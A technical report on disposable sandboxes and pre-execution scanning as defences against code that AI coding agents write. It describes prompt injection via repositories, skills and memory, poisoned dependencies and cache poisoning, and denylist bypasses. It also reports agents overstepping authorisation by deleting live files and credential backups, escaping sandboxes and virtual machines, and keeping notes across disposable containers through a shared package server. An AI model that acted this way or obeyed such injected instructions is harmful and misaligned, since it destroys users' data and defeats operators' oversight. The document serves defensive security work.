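# Disposable environments and pre-execution scanning for code written by AI agents

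## What agents run, and what the two defences are for

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools, most importantly a shell or interpreter that runs the code the model writes. Examples include Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent edits files, installs packages and runs tests until it finishes, often without anyone reading the commands first. Some of that code will be wrong, some will carry out an attacker's instructions, and some will do the task in ways the developer never allowed.

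Two defences deal with this. An ephemeral environment is a sandbox (an environment that limits what code can read, change and reach) that the operator destroys after one run, task or session, so that a compromise inside it cannot last. Pre-execution scanning examines code before it runs and stops whatever looks dangerous. In this section, a run is one agent task from start to finish, including all its commands.

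### The agent loop

The program around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent therefore gets the results of its own output back as new input. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and one user request can involve hundreds of calls. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* fits the whole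 mechanism into six lines of code.

Course slides from UT Austin separate an agent into three layers: the model selects the next step, the harness checks it against policy and routes it, and the operating system carries it out. Nothing changes on disk until the harness acts, so a scanner can check the model's request before it is executed. Some harnesses let users add this check as a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook that compares every third-party package an agent tries to add with the public registry. When the hook blocks a call, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again. With the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 still wrote an outdated version at first in 42 of 144 runs, but 39 of those 42 ended on the latest release. The harness runs the hook every time, whereas a model may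 ignore the same recommendation in its prompt.

However, hooks don't cover programs that a command starts, because the harness can't observe or restrain them. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing the main limits in the operating system, where they apply to every process however it started. An agent described as running in a sandbox may still have tools that run outside it. Codex's sandbox, for example, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers (external programs that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard) have to enforce their own guardrails.

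### Containers, virtual machines and the network

A container is a group of processes that have their own file system and network but share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine without most of the imitated hardware, so it can start quickly enough to be created for one task and then deleted.

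A container's weak points are the kernel it shares with the host and the software that sets it up. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the example of Leaky Vessels, a since-patched flaw in the container software runc that let a crafted container reach the host's files. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for agents and says the extra overhead is often modest compared with that of the model calls.

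An image is the stored set of files from which a container or virtual machine starts. Every environment started from the same image is identical at first, including any faults in the image. A package mirror is an internal server that holds copies of public software packages, so that sandboxes can install them without contacting the public registries directly. Outbound network control, also called egress control, limits which addresses the code inside a sandbox can contact. Its strict form is an allowlist, where only listed destinations can be reached.

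### Four sources of dangerous code

An agent can destroy files by mistake, with no attacker involved and with a script that contains nothing resembling malware. A developer asked Claude Code to make repairs on copies of a project and to leave the working files alone. One job was to rebuild a test folder that contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that point to another location, in this case to the live files. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the agent wrote its own cleanup script, whose safeguard protected the linked folders but not the folders nested below them. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. It also destroyed the project's local version history, and TechRadar's *'I broke something'* adds that Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents.

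In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. NVIDIA lists repositories, pull requests, version histories, the instruction files that agents load at the start of a task, and MCP server responses as places where such text can sit. A pull request might, for example, contain a line telling the agent to send the developer's access keys to an outside address. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, cite an experiment called DDIPE in which openly stated attack instructions never succeeded against strongly defended coding agents, but the same payload (the code that does the harm) got through 11.6 to 33.5% of the time when it sat in documentation that the agent reused.

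A dependency is a third-party package that a project needs, and a poisoned dependency contains an attacker's code. Installing a package can execute code before anyone uses the package. In May 2026, malware in TanStack, a common open-source library, reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Agents create another way for malicious code to get in, because models sometimes generate names for packages that don't exist. Sharma and colleagues point out that an attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it.

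Agents guard against some kinds of bad package better than others. Bagmar and Saraf planted twelve kinds of bad setup instruction in ordinary project files and tried them on nine combinations of harness and model. Agents corrected obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but they almost always installed from untrusted servers. In one comparison, changing only the harness reduced detection of the same attack from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30, a difference that testing the model alone would not have shown.

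The remaining source is a model that pursues its task by means nobody authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies everyday cases of this. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted the backup. Across 500 scenarios, agents overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs in harnesses that proceed by default, depending on the model, and in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. On paired scenarios, removing an explicit statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%.

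*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behaviour, gives an overall rate of 19.51% across four agents and five models. Both benchmarks include only scenarios with a trap that a careless agent would trigger, so these rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary development work. The comparison between harnesses is more reliable. A serious example in the same category is the OpenAI incident of July 2026. According to OpenAI, agents trying to solve a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

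How hard it is to defend against dangerous code depends on where the danger comes from. A script that is dangerous by mistake isn't disguised, so a fairly simple check may catch it. An attacker can test a payload against the scanner in advance, and a capable model that is blocked may look for another way round.

### Three kinds of content a scan may look for

"Dangerous code" covers three different things, and a scanner that does well on one of them may be useless on another.

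Insecure code works but leaves an opening for a later attacker, such as a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. Rashidi reports on SecureVibeBench, a test with 105 programming tasks in C and C++ drawn from real past vulnerabilities. The best pairing of agent and model produced a solution that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. This figure does not quite support Rashidi's conclusion that the agents were more often wrong about security than right, since a solution could also fail because it did not work. Still, it suggests that insecure code is common enough for a strict scanner to halt many runs, with little benefit because the harm mostly comes after people put the code into use.

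Destructive commands delete, overwrite or shut down something of value. Whether they are harmful depends on context, since the same command that clears a temporary folder ruins a project if it runs one folder higher. Many users rely on a denylist, which blocks the commands listed and permits all others. Rashidi cites ShellSieve, an automated test of 1,709 denylists from GitHub, which found 69.0 to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the class of bypass.

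Malicious payloads are code written to do harm, for instance by stealing credentials or opening a remote connection, and the people who write them have good reason to disguise them.

Direct evidence shows that performance differs between these kinds. In RedCode, another benchmark in Rashidi's survey, agents built on 19 language models were given more than 4,000 risky test cases and refused risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs. The kinds also differ in prevalence. In a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, 7.2% had conventional vulnerabilities and 5.5% had tool descriptions poisoned with instructions aimed at the model. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of content the test set contained.

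Some attacks contain no malicious code for a scanner to find. For example, a line in a setup file can redirect installation to an attacker's server. Bagmar and Saraf argue that a detector of malicious package code cannot catch this line because it is ordinary configuration. In their tests, a separate check on names, sources and versions before installation caught most of the attacks that the detector missed.

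### What each defence can do

The practice of discarding environments predates coding agents. The US standards institute NIST lists it as security control SI-14, and Open Security Architecture's *SI-14 Non-persistence* reproduces the text. The control is to start components in a known state and terminate them, so that an adversary has too little time to complete an attack. The rationale, also published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is that some share of attacks will succeed over a long enough period. Discarding state limits persistence, the survival of a compromise beyond the run in which it happened. It also removes what accumulates in a long-lived sandbox, such as cached credentials and code from earlier projects, which leaves an intruder less to find. It gives no protection during a run, and the cleanup script described above needed less than two minutes.

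Pre-execution scanning lowers the chance that a compromise starts. A scanner may check the code against rules, use a second model to review it, or run it in isolation, but it will miss some dangerous code. For this reason, NVIDIA treats all model-written code as untrusted and relies on the sandbox to contain what scanning misses.

| Harm | Discarding the environment | Scanning before the run | What else it takes |
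|---|---|---|---|
| Malware waits for a later run | Removes it, if it stayed inside the environment | Lowers the chance that it gets in | No writable storage shared between runs |
| Code deletes files inside the sandbox | Brings back the starting state, but not newer work | May stop a recognisable deletion | Copies outside the sandbox |
| Code deletes live files on the host or in an outside service | No effect | May stop a recognisable deletion | Read-only access and backups |
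| Code sends out secrets | Ends further theft from that environment; recovers nothing | Lowers the chance | Outbound allowlist, short-lived credentials |
| Insecure code goes into the product | No effect, because the code is the result the user keeps | May flag it, if the scanner looks for this kind | Review and testing |
| Code escapes to the host | No effect on the host | Lowers the chance | A separate kernel and prompt patching |

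Neither defence can recover data that has already left the machine. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI isolated the affected systems, revoked user sessions and replaced the credentials in the affected repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates that mark its applications as genuine, so the company began replacing these too and required its macOS users to update. Wiping the two devices would not have revoked the sessions or replaced the credentials and certificates.

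Both defences also depend on the sandbox's isolation from the host and the network. If malicious code escapes to the host, destroying the sandbox won't remove it. If a scanner passes a program that steals keys, network controls may be the only thing preventing the program from sending them to an attacker. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, describes how controls on outgoing traffic blocked direct theft of secrets over the network, but the agent revealed them in its chat replies. The team recommends keeping long-lived secrets out of the agent's environment and, when a task needs a credential, issuing a short-lived one with narrow rights and revoking it when the task ends.

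## Choosing when to discard an environment and how to reset it

Operators of disposable environments must decide how long to keep each one and how to return it to a clean state. Discarding an environment sooner gives more protection, but the agent then has to rebuild whatever it was using. In this section, a run is still one agent task, a command is a single tool call within a task, and a session is one conversation with a user, which may contain several tasks.

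### How long an environment should live

| The environment lasts for | What a reset costs the agent | What a compromise can reach before the reset |
|---|---|---|
| One command | Packages, background programs and every file that nobody copies out | The inputs of that command |
| One task | Running services, plus packages that the starting image lacks | The repository, credentials and results of that task |
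| One session | Nothing between tasks, everything when the conversation ends | Every later task in the same conversation |
| One user | Little, because resets are rare | Everything the user has worked on since the last reset |

Discarding the sandbox after every command suits self-contained calculations. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* describes a tool that creates a sandbox, runs one program in it and then deletes the sandbox. The program has no outbound network access by default, and whatever it writes is lost unless the caller exports it. In coding, commands usually depend on earlier ones. A test needs the file that the previous command edited, for example, so the operator has to copy the work from each sandbox into the next, along with any malicious change it contains.

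OpenAI and Anthropic keep their hosted coding environments for longer. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex creates a container for each task, sometimes from a cached state. It then checks out the repository and runs a set-up script, which has internet access and can read the project's secrets. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so even an attacker who keeps access for the whole task can't read them from the environment's settings. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a new virtual machine for every Claude Code cloud session.

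AgentCore Runtime, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, also uses a separate environment for each session. It terminates a session's microVM after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, then wipes the memory. The eight-hour limit matters because background work counts as activity, so the idle timer alone might never run out. AWS warns that the service doesn't enforce which user a session belongs to. If a customer's software sends two people to the same session, they share one environment.

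*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that question-answering and web-search agents often send many users' requests through one tool container, whereas coding agents usually get separate ones. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that a sandbox that persists across users lets one session contaminate the next, and recommends one sandbox per session. The paper offers no measurements, but if one user's agent alters a program in a shared sandbox, the altered program is still there when the next user's agent runs it.

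### The case for keeping environments

Mackey (2026), in *Code And Let Live*, calls ephemeral sandboxes obsolete. Mackey's company, Fly.io, sells long-lived cloud computers called Sprites, as the post discloses. Mackey objects that agents rebuild a project's dependencies for every change, and that time limits cut off jobs that spend hours waiting for other services. Developers also set up databases and storage outside the sandbox only because the agent can't rely on its files persisting. An agent that stays on the same machine as the finished application can read the application's logs and fix errors as users run into them.

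The post gives no measurements of the time lost, but *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of total task time across 144 tasks with a median length of 8.1 minutes. Some of that time is the agent's own start-up, which a long-lived environment wouldn't necessarily save. There is also commercial demand for longer-lived environments. InfoQ (2026) describes an AgentCore option for sessions of up to fourteen days, in which customers can run several agents on one host. The option is aimed at work that needs more than eight hours or a GPU, and the short-lived microVM remains the default for brief tasks.

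However, much of the extra work of starting fresh comes from repeating the set-up, and an operator can avoid that without keeping a used environment. Anthropic's service runs the user's set-up script once, saves the resulting file system and starts later sessions from a copy of it. Packages are already on disk in those sessions, but databases and other services have to start again. The service takes this snapshot before the agent launches, so the agent's changes never get into it.

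Mackey's argument is stronger for work that must run continuously, such as a day-long test or an application the agent maintains. An operator who keeps an environment for such work can still give each user a separate one, keep long-lived credentials out of it and restore an early checkpoint after the agent has handled untrusted material. Mackey reports that restoring a Sprite takes about one second. The checkpoint must be older than the compromise, or restoring it will bring the compromise back.

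### What each reset mechanism restores

The most familiar way to reset an environment is to start a fresh container. An image consists of read-only layers, and each container adds a writable layer that holds every change made inside it. The operator stops the container, deletes it along with its writable layer, and starts a new one from the image. This deletes all the changes, including the wanted ones, so the agent again needs the repository and any packages that the image lacks.

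An operator can reset files within an existing environment by discarding an overlay layer. An overlay file system places an empty writable layer over a read-only one. When a program changes a file, the file system copies the file into the upper layer and changes the copy, so the original stays intact. Deleting the upper layer reverts all the files together, but it doesn't stop programs that are already running. Standard Linux overlays also can't change layers after setup, so the operator normally has to shut down programs with open files before swapping a layer.

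A filesystem snapshot saves the disk at a moment the operator chooses, such as just after the packages are installed. Saving is quick because the snapshot and the live disk share every block that hasn't changed. To restore the snapshot, the operator attaches a copy of the saved disk and restarts the programs from the beginning.

A microVM memory snapshot saves the running programs as well. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, its version captures the memory of every process, the disk, open files and network connections. A new microVM continues from that point, so a database that was running before is already running. Malware that was active when the operator took the snapshot would also continue. Network connections may have to be reopened.

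A Git reset restores much less. It returns tracked files to a committed version but doesn't change untracked files, packages outside the repository or running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset repositories this way, so any program still running keeps file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. Other agents save checkpoints in a second, hidden Git repository. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that checkpoints in Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, include untracked files. Those in Hermes, a general-purpose agent, omit any file above 10 MB. Although a Git reset is convenient for undoing a bad edit, it is a poor way to remove an attacker's code, which may be outside the repository or already running.

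Restoring only part of the state causes problems. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent frameworks and restored every run to a random checkpoint with the framework's own tools. In 67.2% of the 1,735 executions, the checkpoint left out internal state that mattered to the task. In 28%, it combined state from different moments. Neither problem occurred with E2B, a cloud sandbox that saves files and memory together. These figures include any mismatch that could change a task's outcome, so the rate of actual security failures would be much lower.

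In one of their demonstrations, an agent removed malware from a repository and scanned the result, which passed. A restore then brought the malware back, but the agent still had the passing result and released the infected version. An operator can prevent this by storing each scan result with a hash of the scanned files (a short fingerprint computed from their contents) and scanning again whenever the files no longer match the hash.

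### How long saving and restoring take

Dong and colleagues compare the common mechanisms with their own system, DeltaBox. The table gives measured averages for CubeSandbox (another sandbox that saves whole virtual machines), E2B and DeltaBox, and typical ranges for the others.

| Mechanism | Time to save | Time to restore | Restores running programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (a separate checkout of the repository) | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | No |
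| Copying the whole directory | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | No |
| Saving a Docker container as an image and restarting | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | No |
| Filesystem snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | No |
| Memory snapshot in Firecracker, a microVM program | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Yes, but the disk needs its own snapshot |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Yes |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes |
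| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes |

DeltaBox is designed for tree search, in which an agent tries several approaches to a problem and returns to an earlier state when one fails. It is fast because it records only what has changed, and most of the environment stays the same between steps. In the searches that Dong and colleagues studied, one step changed on average 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file system. To save a state, DeltaBox freezes the current writable layer of the file system, puts a new one on top and keeps a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. To restore that state, it switches back to the old layers and forks the frozen process, creating a copy that shares the original's memory until one of them changes something.

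Dong and colleagues replayed 30-step searches on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, using a 96-core server. Each search involved about 26 saves and 28 restores. DeltaBox restored a state in 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 milliseconds if it had already dropped the frozen process from memory. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, but the agent didn't have to wait because DeltaBox saved while the model was generating its next step. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total search time with E2B and 1 to 2% with DeltaBox. The researchers ran the competing systems on their own server, so E2B's hosted service may perform differently.

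For removing an intruder, the time E2B and CubeSandbox need to restore a whole virtual machine, about half a second, is a better guide than DeltaBox's millisecond figure. DeltaBox restores processes and project files inside a virtual machine that keeps running. It doesn't restore that machine's kernel, its network proxy or files outside the managed repository. The restore program also runs inside the same machine, so code that had taken over the kernel would survive every rollback.

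### Pre-warmed pools and repeated random numbers

Operators can avoid most of the start-up delay by preparing environments in advance. With a pre-warmed pool, a controller keeps a few clean environments running, gives one to each new task and starts a replacement in the background. Agent Sandbox's *Code Execution* documents such a pool for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. Podala Narasimha considers such fast start-up necessary for giving every session its own sandbox.

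A used environment has to be deleted, not returned to the pool. The term "warm start" can mislead here. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) uses it to mean that AWS Lambda, a service that runs short functions on request, sends the request to a microVM that is already running. That microVM may have handled earlier requests, so a warm start in this sense can mean reusing an environment instead of resetting it.

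Starting many microVMs from one memory snapshot fills a pool quickly, but each clone begins with the same memory, including the internal state of its random-number generators. A software generator calculates each number from that state, so two clones can produce the same "random" sequence until new input changes their state. If both use that sequence to create an encryption key, they may get the same key, and someone who controls one sandbox would know the other's. Corbet (2022) explains in *Random numbers and virtual-machine forks* that an attacker who can predict a generator's output may also be able to eavesdrop on network traffic.

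The usual remedy is an identifier that changes whenever a virtual machine is cloned or restored, which UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies as a random 128-bit number. Software that notices the change can reseed its random number generator, as the Linux kernel does with its own. Generators in ordinary programs can still return identical streams, according to the FOSDEM conference talk *#snapsafety*. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning* notes that forking a process also duplicates the generator, so the same risk applies to systems that fork, such as DeltaBox.

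AWS advises customers to create identifiers and secrets only after a microVM has started, and provides a hook that runs at that point. It also recommends libraries that get random numbers from the operating system, and supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A basic test is to start two clones, have each generate a key by the project's usual method and compare the keys.

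### An example with 200 commands

Suppose a task has 200 commands and each reset takes half a second, slightly more than E2B's average restore. Resetting after every command would take 100 seconds, compared with half a second for a single reset at the end.

The 100 seconds of resets would add 21% to the 8.1-minute median task in *AgentCgroup*, although a task with 200 commands probably takes longer than the median. Tool calls already have some overhead. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed 253,391 tool calls in Codex and found an average of 1.11 seconds per call beyond the tool's own running time, for things like approvals and starting a shell. A small number of very slow calls raise this average, and the median was only 0.13 seconds. At the average rate, the overhead for 200 calls is 222 seconds, and the resets would add 45% to it.

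The half-second reset time applies only if every new environment already contains what the next command needs. If each one also had to spend 20 seconds installing packages, the 200 resets would take 4,100 seconds, more than an hour. The operator could instead save a snapshot after each command and start the next command from it. At E2B's average speeds, saving and starting would take 1.07 + 0.42 seconds per command, or about five minutes for the task. But each snapshot would include whatever the previous command had left behind, so the resets would remove very little.

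For ordinary coding work, resetting once per task is therefore the more sensible default. Per-command sandboxes are still useful for steps where only the output matters, such as running an unfamiliar script.

### When a reset counts as one

A reset removes a compromise only if the compromised code can't prevent the reset or influence what is restored. The trigger must therefore be outside the environment, such as in a cloud platform that deletes the microVM at a fixed time. Many rollback features work from inside the environment. *The Design & Implementation of Sprites* mentions that the copy of Claude Code on each Sprite takes frequent checkpoints without asking. These help undo mistakes, but an agent following an attacker's instructions could take its checkpoints after the damage, or take none.

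A reset also requires an intact host, because the host deletes the old environment and creates the new one. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), a report from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a model that escaped ordinary virtual machines three times. If the host may be compromised, the operator has to rebuild it from a trusted source before relying on another reset.

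Finally, the image or snapshot has to be trustworthy. Podala Narasimha's example configuration specifies the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, so that nobody can substitute a different image under the same name, but a digest doesn't show that the contents are safe. Set-up scripts usually download packages, and a malicious package installed at this stage will be present in every environment created from that image or snapshot. Operators can reduce this risk by building images separately from agent work, with fixed package versions from an internal mirror. They also need to rebuild images regularly to pick up security fixes.

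### Actions outside the sandbox

Restoring a snapshot can't reverse an email, a payment or a change to a database on another machine.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a local rollback system that treats each command like a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no trace. The system runs commands on a list of read-only commands directly and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the workspace, and it restores the copy if the command reports an error. It restored the workspace in all 20 attempts. However, if a command deleted the wrong files without reporting an error, the system would treat it as a success and discard the copy.

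In Yan's tests, installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds with the sandbox, an overhead of about 39%, not the 14.5% Yan reports. Most of the extra time went on copying a 250 MB workspace, and a larger workspace would take longer to copy, whatever the command. Yan acknowledges that no filesystem snapshot can take back a request already sent over the network. If an agent has rented a cloud server, for example, the rollback must include an instruction to shut that server down.

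Restoring an old state can even make matters worse, because it may erase the agent's record of an action and lead the agent to repeat it. In *ACRFence* (2026), all ten trials with a restore led to a duplicate action on a simulated outside service, while none of the ten trials without a restore did.

Recovery can go wrong whether the agent acts first or records the action first. Wu and colleagues set up 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the agent's record of it. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically because the agent repeated it, and in 93 when the record came first, because the agent skipped an action it had never taken. The failure always came at the worst possible moment, so these rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in normal use, but they show that the agent's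 own record isn't enough for reliable recovery. The outside service needs to recognise repeated requests, which it can do if each request has a unique identifier that stays the same when the agent retries.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tries to reverse changes outside the environment. Its system takes local snapshots and passes supported requests to outside services through a proxy, which records how to undo each one. For example, the proxy saves the old values in a database row before the agent changes it. A rollback restores the local snapshot and then sends the recorded undo actions. The system added 1 to 3% to completion time on system and database administration tasks. It can't reverse an outside request that has no undo action. The operator has to hold such requests until a person or a rule approves them, or not give the agent the means to send them.

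### Evidence that a reset destroys

Deleting an environment also deletes most of the evidence of what happened in it: the running programs, the contents of memory, the malware and the files it changed. After an attack, the operator cannot tell what to revoke without knowing which credentials the code could read and which addresses it contacted.

Logs are most reliable when they are sent out of the environment while the agent is still working, before any code inside can alter them. Platforms differ in what they record by default. Google Cloud logs when each sandbox starts and stops, but a program's output reaches the central log only if the operator sends it there. Anthropic routes outbound internet traffic through a proxy that records the hostnames each session requests. An investigator can use these records to see that the code contacted a suspicious server, but not what it sent. Podala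 Narasimha recommends connecting each user request, model call, tool call and approval in a single trace, so an investigator can follow a harmful command back to the text that prompted it.

If something looks wrong, the operator should save the environment's files and memory before deleting it. The operator can first cut network access and then save the state from outside. An E2B snapshot, for example, contains both files and memory, and the service keeps it until someone deletes it. Where only files are available, Google Cloud's tool can export the changed ones as an archive. Without that export, they are permanently lost when the sandbox ends. The operator should also note the image's digest before deleting the environment, because comparing the saved files with the original image will show what the code changed.

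The saved copy may contain working malware as well as secrets, so it should be kept in restricted storage that no agent can read. Google Cloud's tool also has a setting that exports the files after one command and reloads them before the next. This is useful for continuing work, but an archive kept as evidence should never be loaded back into a sandbox that an agent is using.

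## Checking what survives a reset

A reset cleans one environment, but a run (one agent task with all its commands) often writes to other places, such as a package cache or the agent's memory. Surviving state is anything one run writes that a later run, a person or another program reads after the reset. An attacker who can write to this state can affect whatever reads it, even after the old sandbox is gone.

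Some state survives a reset because nobody noticed that a later run could read it, and operators can usually block that access. Other state, such as the agent's edits, has to survive for the agent to be useful. Operators can only limit who writes this second kind of state and check it before anyone relies on it.

### State that survives by accident

| What survives | Who writes it | Who reads it next | How to close it |
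|---|---|---|---|
| Reused "warm" instance | Any code in an earlier run | The next run sent to the same instance | A new instance for every run |
| Shared package or build cache | Package managers and build jobs, including those an agent starts | Every job that restores the same entry | Read-only access for agent runs, and no cache in release jobs |
| Mounted directory | Any code with write access to it | Programs on the host, and other sandboxes with the same mount | Copying files in, or a read-only mount |
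| Leftover credential | Login tools and set-up scripts | Later runs, and anyone who has taken a copy | Short-lived credentials, revoked after the run |
| Account on another service | The agent, or code using its credentials | Anyone with the account's password or key | No right to create accounts, or a clean-up after each run |

When AWS Lambda reuses a warm instance, one process may handle many requests in turn, so data from one request can still be in memory when the next arrives. According to AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies*, data can persist this way for hours. Customers can turn on a mode that never reuses an environment for a different tenant (end customer). According to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, this mode causes more slow starts and adds a charge for each new environment. Two runs for the same tenant may still share an environment, so this mode isn't a substitute for one environment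 per run.

A mounted directory is a host folder that code in the sandbox can open as if it were local. Any changes the code makes to that folder remain after the sandbox is deleted. Podala Narasimha recommends running agent sandboxes under Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard, which rejects containers configured to mount a host folder.

NVIDIA advises using short-lived credentials. It also advises starting each sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the task needs, so that the sandbox doesn't inherit everything on the developer's machine.

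Changes to accounts on other services are easy to overlook. An agent with cloud access can create servers, users or access keys outside the sandbox, and revoking the agent's own credential doesn't necessarily remove them. If each agent has a separate identity, as Podala Narasimha recommends, the operator can find what that agent created in the cloud provider's audit log and delete it.

A package mirror that sandboxes can write to can also carry state between them. In 2026, agents at OpenAI used a shared package server to keep notes across disposable containers.

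### How a build cache connects disposable machines

GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs, typically on machines that exist for one job. To save time, jobs can store downloaded packages and build results in a cache that outlives the machine. Later jobs restore these files and often run them without checking which job wrote them.

In December 2025, the company behind the coding agent Cline added a job in which Claude read each new issue on the project's GitHub page and could run shell commands. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue containing instructions for the model. The job ran in a disposable environment and had no permission to change the source code, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that an attacker who took over the issue job could replace files in that cache. The release job would then run the attacker's code with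 access to Cline's publishing credentials.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't act until Khan made it public on February 9. The company removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the JavaScript package registry. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which remained the current release for about eight hours. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, and contained no malware. Rizwan describes the cache as a possible route to the credentials but doesn't confirm that the thief used it.

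The evidence is firmer for the TanStack attack of May 2026, which reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), cache poisoning was one of three steps in the attack, and the poisoned cache crossed from a fork (an outsider's copy of the project) to the project itself. The attacker also took a publishing token from the memory of a running job and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

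Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It has also replaced its long-lived npm token with temporary ones issued through GitHub's system. Temporary tokens alone wouldn't be enough, because the token stolen in the TanStack attack came from the same system.

On June 26, 2026, GitHub changed its defaults so that jobs outsiders can trigger get read-only access to the main branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This would probably have closed the route in Cline's case. Scheduled jobs count as trusted and can still write to the cache, even if they run an agent that reads untrusted text such as strangers' issues. The operator of such an agent has to restrict the cache separately, which GitHub's new cache-mode setting can do for a single workflow or job.

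### State kept on purpose

| What survives | Who writes it | Who reads it next | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited repository | The agent and every program it runs | Developers, build systems and later agents | A separate branch, with review before merging |
| Exported file | The agent | The user, other programs and later sessions | A fixed format and only the expected file types |
| Long-term memory | The agent or a separate memory program | Later sessions, sometimes in other projects | One memory per user and project, with dated backups |
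| Configuration and instruction files | Users and set-up tools, and in some products the agent | The harness, often before the user types anything | No write access for the agent |

A new coding sandbox usually starts with a copy of the repository, so it includes anything harmful that an earlier run committed. If an agent added a malicious dependency, for example, the next run may install it again in a clean container. The operator has to restore the repository to an earlier commit as well as reset the sandbox.

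Exported files can carry instructions as well as data. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) gives an example with two malicious skills. Skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In the first session, the user asks for a summary of customer support records, and one skill makes the agent save an extra request with the summary. In the second session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to a support portal, and the other skill makes the agent carry out the saved request, which sends an unauthorised copy elsewhere. Clearing the chat history wouldn't help, because the second session already has no access to the first conversation. A stricter export format might help if it has fields for the summary's contents and no place for an extra request.

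### Poisoned memory

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists five coding agents that treat each task as independent, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. It also lists five command-line agents that keep information between sessions, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cline.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker's instruction gets into such a memory. Their agent completed a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session. They added the instruction to the result of one tool call in the first session. After each session, the memory system processed and saved the session's record, and before the next session it retrieved entries relevant to the new task. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems when all the tasks in a series came from the same area.

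| Memory system | Instruction stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent carried it out | Series with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

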